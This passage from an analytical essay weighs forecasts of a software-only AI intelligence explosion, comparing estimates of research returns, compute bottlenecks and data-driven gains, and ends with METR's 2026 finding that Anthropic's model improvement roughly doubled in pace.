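The result is so close to 1 that several of these choices could decide whether it falls above or below. Without the two hardware steps, the same method gives about 2.8. Without the doubling for more capable models, it gives about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which runs from a third of their median to three times it, and put the chance that progress will accelerate after ASARA at about 60 percent. That percentage follows from the median and the width they chose for the range, so it is only as reliable as those two inputs.

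### How much progress in a year

To turn r into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden need to estimate how much ASARA initially speeds up software progress. They define ASARA as AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Progress speeds up far less, since the copies share the same chips for their experiments. Answers from five AI researchers implied that software progress would become 10 or 28 times faster, depending on how the question was asked, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

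They also estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimate that a person's learning from birth to age 30 takes roughly 10^24 operations, and they assume that training ASARA takes about 10^28. Allowing for uncertainty, software could improve by two to six orders of magnitude before training became as efficient as human learning. They add another four to ten because an AI could learn from better data than people do and would not share the brain's physical constraints. They acknowledge that the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude involves a lot of guesswork.

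The last input, p, measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. At the median of 0.3, doubling the workforce raises the pace of progress by only about 23 percent. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With a p of 0.3 and an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last, compared with 25 percent less in the explosive version of the toy model, where p is 1.

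With every input at its median, the model produces only mild acceleration. Software doubles every 11 days at first, and r drops below 1 after about eight doublings, less than three months in. The first year brings about 26 doublings, compared with 32 if software had kept up its initial pace. In this median case, then, nearly all of the gain comes from the initial jump in labour, and the feedback mostly keeps progress from slowing too soon. A high r matters much more for the extreme outcomes, especially if the ceiling is far away.

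Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling four times a year, so 26 doublings amount to six and a half years of software progress. They count this as a little over three years of AI progress because they also assume that software and computing power had each supplied half of the total. With computing power frozen, software has to supply both halves.

The forecast therefore uses the old comparison between algorithms and hardware to convert software doublings into years of progress. The comparison doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. If software had supplied a third of recent progress, the same 26 doublings would count as about two years of progress, and if it had supplied two thirds, they would count as more than four.

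From their simulations, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. They estimate about a 40 percent chance of three years of progress within four months. About three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

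New AI models also take time to train, and a training run of several months would delay an explosion. In a variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs as progress accelerates, and the results hardly change. Davidson and Houlden still describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

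### Efficiency and capability

Using a single r assumes that a more capable AI is equivalent to some number of less capable ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli divides research into tasks that all need doing and distinguishes capability, which is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power gets done on the tasks AI can do.

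An intelligence explosion from software alone requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, so each task gets less compute. Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

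Tadepalli's central estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, which comes to 1.07.

Capability returns are harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the data Tadepalli uses, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Tadepalli credits 46 percent of the growth in horizons to software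 and gets capability returns of 3.45. However, METR chose its tasks to test AI, and a real laboratory may have a larger share of very long projects.

Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations, and learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined.

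The rate of algorithmic progress is very poorly known. The four estimates that Tadepalli combines range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. One of them, the nine-month doubling time behind Davidson and Houlden's 1.4, has a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. OpenAI's 16 months falls within that interval, so their cut from 3 to 1.7 may partly correct for noise.

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, but the two rest on different assumptions. Tadepalli treats doing a task better and doing it with less compute as interchangeable, which omits the extra value that Davidson and Houlden assign to more capable models. If they are right, 1.07 is too low. For comparison, Tadepalli also lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for language models, which is higher, at 1.89.

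Tadepalli's model omits one factor that could make an explosion more likely and another that could make it less likely. It counts AI becoming much better than people at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency on that task, so it does not capture an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also includes only the computing power that runs the automated researchers, and leaves out the possibility that their experiments will run short of it.

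## Would software keep improving if computing power stopped growing?

Nobody has measured software progress in AI while computing power stood still. The figures for image recognition and language models, and the time horizons that Tadepalli used, all come from years when researchers were getting more chips. Hanson suspected in 2013 that better hardware let people find better algorithms. The historical rates of software progress are consistent with this, and if he was right, progress would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing.

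A compute bottleneck is a limit that computing power places on software progress, no matter how many researchers there are. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers might be waiting for the same machines. Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs, so their benefits would stop growing if the runs stopped getting larger.

### Can researchers replace chips?

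Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI labs can substitute labour for research compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is 2 if a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a lab to use 2 percent more compute per researcher to produce the same research at the lowest cost. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, research output approaches a ceiling however much labour the lab adds.

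In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, progress on fixed chips keeps accelerating only if each advance makes the next proportional advance easier to find. But in that case a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

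Software progress has no ceiling if r, the returns to research effort, is exactly 1. With computing power fixed, r has to be higher than 1 to avoid a ceiling, because labour supplies only part of the research effort. According to an automated summary, Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives compute about two thirds of the weight. That cuts the effective returns to a third of r, which puts them below 1. Others made smaller reductions. Eth and Davidson halved r to allow for fixed hardware, and Davidson and Houlden reduced it by a quarter to allow for the lost growth in experiments.

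Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures on wages, staff, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs used so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which suggests that chips and researchers are good substitutes.

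They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment of that size became more expensive, even as computation got cheaper. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, so they probably can't do without it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

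I would trust neither number very far.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every lab and year, so the data could hardly have shown labs trading such experiments for staff. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 when they use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculate compute prices differently. The elasticity remains unknown, and much depends on whether progress requires experiments close to frontier size.

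### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examined the other possible bottleneck, the size of the training run. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain that estimate, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had each made training less than twice as efficient. Even with generous estimates for what they could not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

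They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes, and the transformer's lead grew with scale. To match it, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a low level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher one. (An earlier version of the comparison gave 6.3 times at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.) Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives these gains:

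| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Better split of compute between model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | No |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total, measured in factors of ten. This is close to Hanson's idea that some algorithms become worthwhile only on bigger machines. It also means that algorithms outpaced chips only for large training runs. For a run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to a decade of Moore's law.

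The measured rate of progress also depends on the design used as the baseline. Suppose transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, are trained on more compute every year. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but it stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer, so by that measure there is no growth. The growth relative to the LSTM requires no new inventions, but it would stop as soon as training runs stopped growing.

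The transformer would still have helped if compute had stopped growing in 2017, the year it appeared. By the same extrapolation, the modern version's lead over the LSTM was already about 77-fold at that year's compute levels, and it has grown since then because training runs got larger. With fixed computing power, automated researchers could still get the initial jump from a new design, but they would need to keep finding designs that good, and the past decade produced very few.

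The evidence for this comes from tiny models. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post that estimates software progress at 10× a year, thinks scale is only part of the explanation. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet at 10× a year the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. Ho attributes most of the gain to better data. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. He also notes that models kept improving in the year before he wrote even though training compute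 didn't grow much, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

Some data improvements that save compute would not help a lab at the frontier. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. But somebody had to train BERT first, and copying it with less compute does not produce anything better than BERT. Better exercises for training a model's reasoning might produce a better model, though Ho says gains from data could also depend on scale.

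Ho's argument could raise or lower estimates of r. If software improves 10× a year rather than the 3× that some estimates assume, r roughly doubles for the same growth in research effort. But those estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and nobody knows how much to subtract. Ho concluded that a software explosion was less likely than he had thought, but he did not rule it out.

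### Ways around the bottleneck

Critics of the software explosion had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson worked out what such numbers would mean for AI research if labour and compute currently count equally:

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible software progress on fixed chips, relative to today |
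|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.7 | about 6× |
| 0.83 | about 30× |
| 0.87 | about 100× |
| 1 | no ceiling |

Davidson thinks that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, even on today's chips. He therefore puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He has good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. It comes from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. It also measures the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. However, his own range is a judgement about what such researchers could do, and within it fixed computing power could still slow progress substantially. By his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 10-fold at an elasticity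 of 0.83, compared with 32-fold at 1.

He also argues that researchers need experiments, and that better algorithms let them run more of them on the same chips. This works if the experiments can stay the same size, but fails if they have to keep pace with the largest training runs, because a lab would use the better algorithms in those runs too. Whitfill and Wu make this point when they set up their second estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved much less for small runs than for large ones, which weakens the argument further.

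Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments have already become scarcer, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow, which is evidence against an elasticity near zero. But if larger runs were making algorithms look better, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, measured progress could have stayed steady even as researchers found fewer new ideas.

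Small experiments might be enough to keep software improving. A lab that can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model this is a one-time gain, so it removes the bottleneck only if AI keeps getting better at making predictions from smaller and smaller runs. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with very small models, so if their extrapolation is sound, small runs can reveal which designs will do well at scale. But an influential 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small, and researchers corrected it in 2022.

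Davidson's last reply is that labs need only one way to improve AI without using much compute, which could be work on post-training, on the tools around a model or on data. Neither empirical study tests this. Gundlach and colleagues leave out reasoning and reinforcement learning, where a model learns from trial and error, and Whitfill and Wu treat all research as a single activity. Ho points to early evidence that gains from reinforcement learning also depend on scale, and suspects that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time. Davidson's reply is plausible mostly because so little is known about these methods.

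Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a lasting compute freeze, researchers would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university labs already do. If so, past progress overstates how much software would depend on compute in an intelligence explosion. This seems to me the best reason not to simply extrapolate the results of Gundlach and colleagues.

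Davidson's and Ho's estimates are closer than one would expect from their arguments. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of at least five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year on fixed hardware, and Ho gives about a 15 percent chance of something similar.

### Signs of feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining once each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 15 percent. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year, which makes the returns to research about 1. Across past models, a given percentage increase in compute goes with a rise in capability that implies a factor of 6.5 in their equation. They assume that better algorithms work just as well as more compute. With returns of 1, the threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15.

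The observed figure of 9 percent is based on Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent. Estimates of how much AI helped with engineering work varied then and did not clearly show any gain. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which comes to 9 percent for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. If it was actually twofold, the figure would be about 4 percent.

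The threshold is no more certain. Using Ho's figure of 10× a year instead of 3× lowers it to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. If half of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from growing compute and would vanish without it, the threshold rises to about 31 percent. The equation holds compute fixed, but its inputs come from years when compute was growing, so they may include progress that depended on that growth.

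METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether its AI progress had accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the main estimate to 1.4.

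METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Compute was still growing at the time. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This makes it likely that AI is speeding up research, but steady growth in compute can still support faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work rose 100-fold in six months, so at least one lab has been giving its automated researchers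 far more chips.

A doubling of the pace is also weak evidence of where a ceiling might be, because it fits under every ceiling in Davidson's table. It counts against the idea that extra AI labour is useless without more large experiments, unless the labs were also running more of those. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic will presumably keep adding chips during that year.

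A lab could test the software-only case directly by randomly giving some teams more researchers or AI agents and others more compute. Ho and Whitfill have proposed randomizing compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments would be expensive and suggest starting with a cheaper method, by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
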